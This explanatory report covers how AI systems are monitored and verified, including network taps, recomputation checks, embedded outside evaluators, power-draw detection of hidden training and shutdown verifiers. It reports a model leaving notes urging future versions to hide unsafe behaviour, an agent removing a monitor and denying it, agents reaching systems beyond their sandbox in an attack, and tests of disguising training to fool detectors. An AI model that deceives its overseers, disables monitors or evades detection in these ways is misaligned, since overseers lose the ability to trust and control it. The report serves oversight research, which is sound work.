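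Random sampling is therefore much better at testing how a data centre uses its capacity than at finding one group of misbehaving agents. For an incident like July's, the hashes would be more useful once somebody had complained. Hugging Face could have named the hours of the attack, and an inspector could have demanded all the traffic for those hours without relying on the developer to find the relevant files.

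### When the same calculation gives a different answer

The detection formula assumes that repeating an honest computation always gives the same result, but on AI hardware it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. When rounding to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. An AI chip splits long sums among many circuits, and the order can depend on the chip, the software, and how many requests the chip processes together.

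The inspector can allow for small differences, but a loose tolerance lets some lies through and a strict one causes false alarms. If the tolerance is so loose that a check catches a misreported piece only half the time, and q is 1 per cent, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of catching a lie, compared with 95 per cent when every check is exact. If the tolerance is so strict that one honest piece in a thousand fails, 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm, and 11,000 checks a day would raise about eleven. A host that gets caught could then blame a malfunction. Any tolerance could also let the host hide a message in its outputs by choosing among the versions that the inspector would accept.

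Baker and colleagues list six sources of variation in running a trained model and offer a fairly simple remedy for each. For example, the host can record its random seeds, and the inspector can rerun whole batches of requests together. Integer arithmetic would stop results from depending on the order of operations, but the host would have to convert its models.

Cankaya thinks the host can mostly carry on as before if it keeps better records of the exact model, the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while a model is running. With these records, a different machine could imitate the original order of additions and get exactly the same result. Cankaya has demonstrated this for Qwen3 4B, a small model with four billion parameters, using a program not yet optimised for speed.

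Slow checks are tolerable when there are few of them. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulating AI chips takes about 10,000 times the normal amount of computing. Even at that rate, 300 checks would use about as much computing as three million ordinary requests, or 0.02 per cent of a day's work for Cankaya's fleet.

Training is harder to check. The chips in a training run exchange far more data with each other than they send outside the cluster, so inspectors need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on much faster links. A host might also invent a training history that passes when an inspector reruns parts of it. Baker and colleagues describe several defences against this, but these have had only limited testing.

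### Built, tested or only drawn

Baker and colleagues don't give a total price for the separate devices. To keep margins of error small, they think every AI chip might need its own sensor or tap, which would mean millions of them. Using one for each server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Tapping individual chips would also require manufacturers to redesign connections that carry terabytes a second. A more realistic rate for a link between servers is 100 gigabytes a second, but even that would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to keep only a sample. But storing users' requests and the answers would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of running the model.

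They think a determined state could probably get around both the on-chip and the separate-device layers until substantial further research is done. In early 2025, little or no work was under way on most of the specific problems they list. The grants they mention total $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected to be announced in 2025. These sums are tiny compared with the cost of the data centres concerned.

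There has been some progress since then. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses supply-current measurements from an NVIDIA H200, a recent AI chip, taken with sensors from the engineering company Amodo Design. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments with the simpler idea of limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data, so that they can run models but can't practically train large ones. Amodo has built a prototype limiter.

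The chokepoint device is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for components.

| Part of the design | State of development |
|---|---|
| Splitters, data diodes and traffic recorders | In commercial use, though not against a hostile state |
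| Current sensors on AI chips | Working on an NVIDIA H200 |
| Limits on data exchange between chips | Prototype and experiments |
| Removal of hidden signals from packet headers and timing | University prototype on a programmable switch, but no fixed-circuit version |
| Chokepoint device that both sides can check | Simulated in software |
| Exact recomputation on a different kind of machine | Demonstrated for one small model |
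| Guarded room with machines from three parties | On paper |

Nobody has yet worked out how to install the taps securely, or even how to power them without giving one side a way to interfere.

A developer that distrusts only its own agents could leave out most of the unproven parts. It could put a splitter on the link between its research network and the internet, and send the copied traffic through a data diode to a recorder with separate administrators. It could buy all of this equipment today. But the recorder would belong to the developer, so an outsider who wanted to rely on it would have to send someone to check in person where the cable goes.

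## The case for people from outside organisations

An inspector can trace a cable only if the developer lets them into the building. Sealed records and inside monitors have the same weakness, since they show an outsider only what the developer agrees to show. Some people conclude that the company itself is the most important interface, because whoever controls access, scope and publication also controls what any instrument can show. On this view, the witness has to be an outside body with standing access and the right to publish.

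This stretches the definition of a witness, which concerns an AI system and not its owner. But a company can withhold evidence at least as effectively as an agent. The METR and Redwood investigators could say almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff handled the June 27 alert, because the agreed terms left out the company's safeguards, and no tap or hash chain would have changed that.

### Moving the evaluator inside

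In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, quickly endorsed the idea. An *embedded evaluator* comes from an outside organisation and works inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Later that month, six technology companies made a voluntary promise at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between the companies and the evaluators, who have no common rules to rely on.

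Outside evaluators have usually tested a model around the time of its release and reported how it performed. Some had less than a week before release, and others had more than 20 working days. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says embedded evaluators could also watch training, talk to staff, and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. They could then find out whether a worrying incident was a one-off or part of a pattern.

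Tests from outside have also become less informative as models have improved. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points to *evaluation awareness*, which means that a model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. One response is what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, in which evaluators examine earlier versions of the model, the tasks and rewards in its training, and how the developer reacted to warning signs.

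UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. OpenAI discovered and published this itself. Outside researchers embedded in the company might find similar behaviour, which an outsider who tested only the released model might never learn of.

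### Four claims about OpenAI's models

In Apollo Research's method, a developer makes a specific claim about the safety of its models, and the evaluator tries to verify or refute it. On November 16, Apollo announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. All four concern subversion, which Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors.

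The table gives examples of evidence for and against each claim. They are illustrations and do not come from Apollo's plan.

| Claim | What could refute it | Why it is hard to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not give models an incentive to subvert | Rewards that rose when a model got round a safeguard | Training can encourage a habit indirectly |
| Strong tests and deliberate provocation do not bring out subversion | A test in which a model disables its monitor | A better test might succeed, and the model may recognise tests |
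| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One transcript with a clear attempt | Nobody can read every transcript |
| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Known attempts that the monitors miss | Somebody has to supply the known attempts |

A single transcript might refute the third claim, and OpenAI may already have published the relevant case, in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitor and then denied it. The case would clearly count as subversion only if the model was trying to evade the monitor, which OpenAI has not established. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers specific models and periods, so a claim about other models or later months could be true despite the Astra case.

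The third claim is harder to confirm because a random sample can miss rare attempts, just as random checks on a data centre can miss a small group of agents. If Apollo reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random and finds no attempt, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand contains an attempt it would recognise. Across ten million sessions, that still allows for almost 10,000 such attempts. If Apollo would recognise only half of the attempts it reads, the limit doubles to almost 20,000. The third claim therefore depends on the fourth, because finding no subversion is reassuring only if subversion would have been visible.

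To test the fourth claim, Apollo needs transcripts that it knows contain attempted subversion, so that it can count how many attempts the monitors catch. If the second claim is true, ordinary testing won't supply any. Researchers can tell or train a model to misbehave, but such a model may discuss its plans more openly than one that came up with them itself.

The method is useful because it makes the developer commit to claims that an evaluator can refute, which is rarely possible with a general assurance. But it also concentrates attention on those claims. None of the four covers whether staff will stop a dangerous run after an alert, which is the step that failed at OpenAI on June 27.

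### Checking a company's test or running a different one

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the company's own assessment. Outsiders can rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or check whether the results support the company's decision. Each approach misses something. For example, a reviewer may notice that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles rather than at real attacks, but won't find a bug in the scoring program without running it. Someone who reruns the exercise may find the bug but not question the design.

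When the aim is robustness, outsiders test the model with their own methods, so they can find problems the company did not think to look for. Supplementation means lending the company expertise or extra staff, which is useful but doesn't really check its claims.

OpenAI's November agreements cover all three. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which is mostly confirmation. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It chooses its own priorities and experiments within the agreed limits, so this is a robustness assessment. Apollo's pilot combines confirmation and robustness assessment. Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside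 models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, though it will also publish what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

An outside assessment is stronger evidence when the assessor ran different tests and reached the same conclusion as the developer than when the assessor found the developer's tests well designed. The Frontier Model Forum says that confirmation may be enough for a model far from dangerous capabilities, while a model close to them might need both. It also lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look, which supporters of standing access object to.

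### What evaluators asked for and what they got

An open letter of September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out what embedding would have to involve. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and Transluce and so have a direct interest in the terms. The letter has five conditions:

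1. Evaluators are independent of AI companies and keep full editorial control. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can disclose their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish findings and evidence. Before publication, the company gets a limited time to redact material for a short list of reasons, such as security and privacy.
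4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the funding continues even when they reach such conclusions.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describe them in some detail. OpenAI's terms differ between its four assessors, and those for Apollo are among the clearest.

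| | The letter asks for | Anthropic gives METR | OpenAI gives Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | What senior staff use for similar work | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | What relates to the agreed claims, models and periods |
| Off limits | Sensitive data about customers and other third parties | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
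| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Staff can share what they would tell a colleague in the same field, outside those categories | Only staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| Publication | Full editorial control | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo's own conclusions, with limits on reporting what staff said |
| Redactions | Only for listed reasons, in a limited time | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions |
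| Comment on redactions | Openness about the terms of the evaluation | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the letter's. The main difference is model architecture, which Anthropic exempts but the letter would not. This could matter for monitoring, because a model's architecture affects how much it can work out without writing anything down. Most evaluators at Anthropic also get less than METR does. Those on the lowest of its three tiers, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, need the company's approval to publish. The consulting company Accenture, another evaluator, runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition.

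OpenAI's terms are further from the letter and from Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who has not been approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

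The missing messages matter because agents' transcripts can't show why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue, or why the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't heard of the message board. Anyone looking into those questions would start with what people wrote to each other. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed work is narrower.

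Transluce has a different limit, since it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An assessor under the same rule could not have published its findings about the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack.

The rule on conversations is easier to defend. Apollo can report what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is sensible because an employee may be mistaken, but OpenAI is the party under examination and can decline to confirm a true statement. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. That is an improvement on the summer's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, where METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions.

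The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. Weeks before OpenAI announced its pilots, it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If so, interviews will be less useful whatever the reason for the dismissals, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them what to look for.

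### Secrets that an evaluator could carry away

The companies' main objection is that evaluators with the same access as employees would also learn company secrets. In October, Reuters reported that developers worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. This worry is plausible because METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Reuters also found that both companies had wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors.

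It is hard to separate a company's trade secrets from the information an outside evaluator needs. The evaluator has to know how the company trains its models to judge whether the training rewarded deception, and that information is also valuable to competitors.

Ordinary precautions reduce the risk that outside evaluators will leak confidential information. In the summer's pilot review, the evaluators' devices never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as it can, which it calls the principle of least privilege. Developers already face a similar risk whenever an employee leaves for a competitor.

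Evaluators, like developers, need to keep some information secret. A developer that sees an evaluator's test questions in advance could train its model to answer them, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that outside evaluation has to protect the privacy of both sides.

In a proposal called "auditor in a box", an openly available language model reads the secret material in place of a human auditor. The model runs in an isolated area of a chip, of the kind that attestation relies on. For example, an evaluator might use it to find out whether a developer has trained a model on its chain of thought, which might teach that model to keep its plans out of the text.

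1. The evaluator and the developer write a plan that specifies the data, the instructions to the model in the box, each step of the analysis, and the form of the answer. Both sign it.
2. The chip attests that it is running the agreed software.
3. The developer encrypts its training records so that only the box can read them, and sends them in.
4. The model reads the records and answers the question.
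5. A simple program lets out one bit, for yes or no, and nothing else.

At one bit a week, a year of answers comes to 52 bits, less than seven characters of ordinary text. That is too little to contain a training recipe, though a single "yes" can be a secret if competitors want to know whether the company uses a certain technique. If the box wrongly reports a violation, the developer can give it more evidence to examine without showing that evidence to the evaluator.

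The box still depends on the chip's security and the model's judgement. Because anyone can download the model, a dishonest developer could practise misleading a private copy. Choosing at random among several models at the last moment would make this harder. The two sides also have to agree on the exact wording of every instruction, which could take as long as negotiating a contract.

The larger problem is that the box can analyse only the data someone puts into it. It can't detect whether the developer left out half of the training records, or whether an agent falsified a transcript before it went in. A person with wide access to the developer's systems has to confirm that the right data reach the box, recheck this periodically, and work out which questions are worth asking. The box could therefore reduce what evaluators need to see in routine checks, but it can't replace the evaluators.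 A demonstration version runs from start to finish, but it doesn't yet keep the two sides' data secure, and nobody with a motive to cheat has tested it.

### The arrangements in place by late 2026

METR's arrangement with Anthropic was the most extensive of those announced by late November. Six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools, and METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was leading Accenture's work with Anthropic, which was at an early stage. Anthropic was also in talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

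OpenAI signed its four agreements only on November 16, and all four were for a first phase. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the remaining three claims. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with about eight weeks of work with broader access in early 2027. A second, wider METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depended on agreement about its scope.

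Most of the evidence that outsiders had published by then came from shorter or narrower work, including the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the summary of the pilot monitoring review, METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and a pilot review by SecureBio. This work is enough to show that outsiders find things that companies miss or don't report. Whether employee-like access reveals much more will be clearer once METR publishes its first risk assessment under the new terms.

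Working inside the company also makes evaluators less independent. If they use the developer's computers and tools, the developer's agents may be able to reach those systems, as OpenAI's agents reached the company's research systems on July 19. Evaluators could keep their notes and analysis on separate machines, but the developer might see that as a way for secrets to leak.

Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects METR's team to use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents and still leave some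 unread. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to hand most of their reading to AI agents.

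## What an outside witness can understand

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had more text than they could read, whereas an inspector with a power meter has only power readings and must infer from them what the chips were doing. An agent can hardly falsify these readings, but people who prefer inside monitors think the lack of detail makes physical witnesses nearly useless for judging an agent's conduct. People who prefer separate devices reply that a crude fact is more useful than a detailed story the agent may have written itself.

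### Six places to watch from

Suppose an agent copies a customer list to an outside address. Its chain of thought may include the reason, and its transcript may include the command. A record of *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system, would show a program opening the file and then opening a network connection. A screen recording might show nothing if the agent worked in the background. Network equipment would log a few megabytes going to an unfamiliar address, and a power meter would register the same draw as any other short task.

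| Vantage point | What it reveals | What it cannot reveal | What the watched system can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and often what kind of work they are doing | Content and purpose | The amount and rhythm of its work, but not the meter |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how much | Encrypted content, and anything that stays inside a machine | The timing, size and destination of what it sends |
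| System calls | Which files, programs and connections a program used | Why it used them, and whether the user had agreed | The recorder, if it gains administrator control of the machine |
| Rendered screen | The result as a user would see it | Anything hidden or in the background | Whatever the screen displays |
| Transcript | Instructions, commands and results | Events that never reached the logger | Entries, if it can reach the capture point |
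| Chain of thought | Plans and reasons, when the model writes them down | Reasoning that the model leaves out | All of it, since the model is the author |

The rows run roughly from the hardest to falsify to the easiest, but engineers can change the order by where they keep each record. For example, a transcript that a logger seals on the model's own server is better protected than a list of system calls stored on the machine where the agent has a shell. The value of a record can also depend on the model. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less informative than that of earlier models.

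### Reading another computer's memory

Security engineers faced the same trade-off with ordinary computers. An intruder who takes over an operating system can make it give false answers to any security program that runs on it. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) therefore put the monitor on a separate plug-in card, which had its own processor and read the computer's memory without going through the operating system. The card compared fingerprints of the system's core code with those from a clean copy and reported differences to another machine over its own connection.

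Copilot took its readings at intervals, so it missed any change that an intruder made and reversed between two readings. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2012) dealt with this in *Vigilare* by attaching separate hardware to the memory bus, which carries data between processor and memory. Their monitor could detect each change as it crossed the bus.

Both devices got their data without the computer's cooperation, but they still had to interpret it. Memory is a long row of numbers, and a number may be part of a program, a password or a photograph. Engineers call the difference between the raw numbers and their meaning the *semantic gap*. To interpret the numbers, a monitor needs a map of where the operating system keeps things, and the operating system maintains that map. Later researchers showed that a compromised computer could use this to make outside monitors misinterpret memory they had read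 correctly.

An accountant would be in the same position if someone had swapped the column headings in a ledger of genuine figures. Locking up the ledger would not help. The accountant would need to get the correct headings from someone else or ask a question that doesn't depend on them.

The gap is even wider for AI. An operating system has documentation, but a language model's working memory consists of millions of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Even a device that read all of an AI chip's memory would therefore produce data that nobody fully understands.

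### Telling training from other work

Physical signals contain much less information than memory, but some questions can be answered with very little. In *WattsUpDoc*, Clark, Ransford and colleagues (2013) used the power draw of medical devices to detect malware. Installing antivirus software on such devices is often impractical because hospitals and manufacturers can't freely change equipment that has passed its safety checks. A device that repeats a few tasks all day has a regular power draw, so an extra program stands out.

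An AI data centre does more varied work, but the designers of international agreements especially want to know whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one, which engineers call *inference*. In training, the model processes some examples, the software calculates how each parameter should change, and then it applies the changes. This last stage, which inference doesn't have, mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

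In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for these traces with a current probe clamped around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI, and trained a detector to sort them. They tested it on models whose recordings were not used in training.

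Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that NVIDIA chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The method needs no new equipment, but the results hold only if the chip's owner can't falsify the readings.

A third method needs only one power meter for a whole building, provided it takes at least two readings a second. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a steady beat. The beat drifts when a chip overheats or a network link slows down. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) track this beat with a technique that physicists use to search for faint gravitational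 waves. They had no measurements from a real data centre and tested the method on simulated ones.

All three teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors:

| Source of the signal | Without a disguise | With the most effective disguise tested |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from the chip (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Probe on the power cables (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% after adding a rule for the dip |
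| Simulated meter for a whole building (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% of training runs caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate | As few as 27% of five-minute periods caught, but 87% of runs within a day |

The percentages show that disguises work better on a short recording than on a long one. A real training run lasts weeks, and the owner has to keep it disguised throughout. The percentages count different things, so they don't show which method is best.

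Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The most effective one in the data-centre simulation didn't slow the chips, but the model learned less from each calculation, and in a small experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. An owner might accept that, but an agreement that nearly doubles the computing needed to cheat has some value even if it misses some cheats.

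False alarms are a bigger practical problem than you would expect from the accuracy figures. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of work that was not training. If 200 chips in a fleet of 200,000 were training in secret, the detector would flag almost all of them, along with about 6,100 other chips, so only about one alarm in 32 would be correct. Inspectors could improve on this by watching for longer, or by looking for groups of chips flagged together, since large models train on many chips at once.

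Network traffic should also help a witness classify the work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests doing this from measurements on network switches as well as on chips. Chips exchange heavy traffic during training, which would give a tap inside the cluster a strong signal. However, the results from power measurements don't show how accurate classification from network traffic would be.

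### Comparing the signal with a declaration

A detector that learns from examples of secret training may miss a disguise that its designers didn't think of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* instead describes a detector that learns only what declared work looks like. The owner declares what the chip will do, and the detector treats anything else as suspicious.

Tom Kimpson, who carried out the study, recorded an H200 while it was idle, while a model read prompts, and while it generated text. He divided the recordings into five-second windows and trained software to score how unusual each window was. He set the threshold at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

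The detector caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, some only five seconds long, and usually took about three seconds to do so. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, though the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time. The half hour of text generation produced no false alarms, but a test that short can't rule out a rate as high as six an hour. The study also used only one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson didn't adapt any of the disguises to the detector.

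The reference recording is the weak point, because the owner's chip has to produce it. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor may raise the alarm almost constantly. In a test with no idle time in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, because the inspectors would notice it at once. But if forbidden training gets into the reference, the monitor can miss hidden training, and the inspectors couldn't tell this from the lack of alarms they would see with an honest owner.

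Inspectors can test whether the monitor works by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm goes off. In one silent failure, the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so this test would have exposed the problem immediately. In another, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training but completely missed a disguised run. The test therefore has to resemble the training an owner would try to hide.

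This is another form of the semantic gap. The current was genuine and the probe measured it correctly, but the reference used to interpret it was wrong. The party under inspection had supplied that reference.

An alarm from this monitor also means less than one from a monitor that detects training. It shows only that the chip did something its owner had not declared, which might be running a secret model or a maintenance job the owner forgot to list. Undeclared work with no connection to AI set it off 99.8 per cent of the time. Inspectors would have to treat an alarm as a reason to ask questions, as nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly.

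### How much work, and what for?

Recognising a type of work is easier than measuring how much of it was done. A power meter measures energy, and the same amount of energy can support very different amounts of calculation, depending on the number format and even on the numbers themselves. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much hidden work this allows.

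Suppose a declared operation costs between one and two units of energy, and some other kind of operation costs half a unit. The owner declares 100 operations and the meter shows 200 units. An honest owner could have run 100 expensive operations. A dishonest one could have run 100 cheap ones, using 100 units, and spent the other 100 units on 200 hidden operations. In general, if the owner declares D operations,

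hidden operations ≤ ((highest cost − lowest cost) × D + S) ÷ cost of a hidden operation

where S is the uncertainty about energy that goes on things other than calculation, such as keeping the chip ready. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

These figures are close to what Kimpson and colleagues measured on NVIDIA A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity for declared work. (The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format.) That upper limit may not be achievable, but in a working example they hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity from the meter. The true limit is therefore between these two figures, and even the lower one would be far too loose for a treaty.

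If inspectors could repeat the declared work on their own chips, the limit would fall to 0.34, and further assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip would lower it to 0.059. But repeating the work helps only if the inspectors know how fast the owner's chip was running, which they can't yet measure reliably. Without that information, the limit stays at about one. A power meter is therefore much more useful with recomputation than without it.

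A power meter, however precise, would not have exposed the July attack, because it registers the same kind of work when a model writes an attack as when it writes a poem. Physical signals are worth investing in to catch secret training runs, but monitoring what agents do with their tools requires a record of their actions.

### Checking outcomes

An agent's actions are hard to judge if the witness has to work out what the agent intended, but sometimes checking the result is enough. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications by clicking and typing. Before the agent starts, the user states what should change and what must stay the same. If the task is to postpone a meeting by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement to the team have to change, but a flight booking must not.

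When the agent reports that it has finished, a separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and checks both lists. The verifier has no access to the agent's reasoning. It also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so that the agent isn't credited with something that was already true.

The complete system met every requirement in 21 of 36 test tasks, compared with 18 for an agent working directly on the same applications and 17 for an agent that wrote a plan first. The direct agent often stopped before its changes had been saved, and the planning agent sometimes altered neighbouring fields. The complete system took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. Its lead of three or four tasks is small, and these figures measure only how often the whole system completed a task correctly. Measuring the verifier's error rate would require counting how often it approved a bad result or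 rejected a good one.

Anyone can understand what is on a screen, so a user who disagrees with the verifier can look at the calendar themselves. But a screenshot omits whatever the application doesn't display, such as a copy of the calendar that the agent sent elsewhere. An agent that controls the computer also controls what appears on its screen. The verifier would be closer to an independent witness if it opened the calendar from a different computer, through an account the agent couldn't use.

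Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, applies the same idea to stopping an agent, which doesn't necessarily stop the programs it started, the tasks it scheduled or the other agents it gave work to. In Lu's design, the test environment records all of these, and the agents cannot change the record. At shutdown, a controller uses the record to cancel the work and withdraw the permissions behind it. An independent verifier checks for running programs, pending tasks and remaining access only after the shutdown, so that it doesn't delay an urgent stop.

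The verifier does not have to determine what the agent was trying to achieve. Checking one specific safety condition can be much easier than doing the agent's task, so a simple program can check a very capable agent. Lu calls this solve-verify asymmetry, and adds that it does not hold for every safety condition and that a passed check confirms only the conditions it covered. The article presents a design without tests, so it gives no error rates.

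Copilot's history suggests that a list of running programs may be unreliable, because it normally comes from the operating system, and an agent with administrator control could falsify it. The crude outside signals become useful again here because they can help show whether anything is still running. Kimpson and colleagues measured 63 to 96 watts on an idle A100, whereas their data-centre study gives about 370 watts for a fully loaded one. A meter could therefore confirm that the AI chips had stopped. A small program on an ordinary processor might barely affect the reading, but a tap could show whether the program was still communicating.

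The check also has to cover all the machines the agents use. In July, OpenAI's agents were also using a sandbox and a storage account at other companies, so a verifier that examined only OpenAI's machines could have correctly found nothing running there while work continued elsewhere. Lu acknowledges that shutdown can stop only what the evaluators still control.

### Is complete monitoring impossible?

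In *On monitorability of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot monitor advanced AI systems closely enough to foresee some of their abilities. New abilities can emerge unexpectedly, and the systems are too complex for people to understand fully, so an observer may not know what to look for. If he is right, none of the six vantage points can give dependable warning of what the next model will be able to do.

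A witness to narrow facts makes no such forecast. It doesn't need to understand the model at either end of a cable to establish that no data crossed it between midnight and six, and its answer would be just as reliable if the model were far more capable. The same is true of checking whether an account still has its permissions. These are facts about equipment and records, so Yampolskiy's argument doesn't apply to them.

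It does affect the choice of facts, because somebody has to decide in advance which cables, accounts and programs to check, and that requires some idea of what the agent might do. Before the July attack, a witness could have correctly confirmed that OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet and still missed the route through the package service. A more capable agent will probably find more routes that are missing from the list, so the list as a whole becomes less reliable even if each item on it remains reliable.

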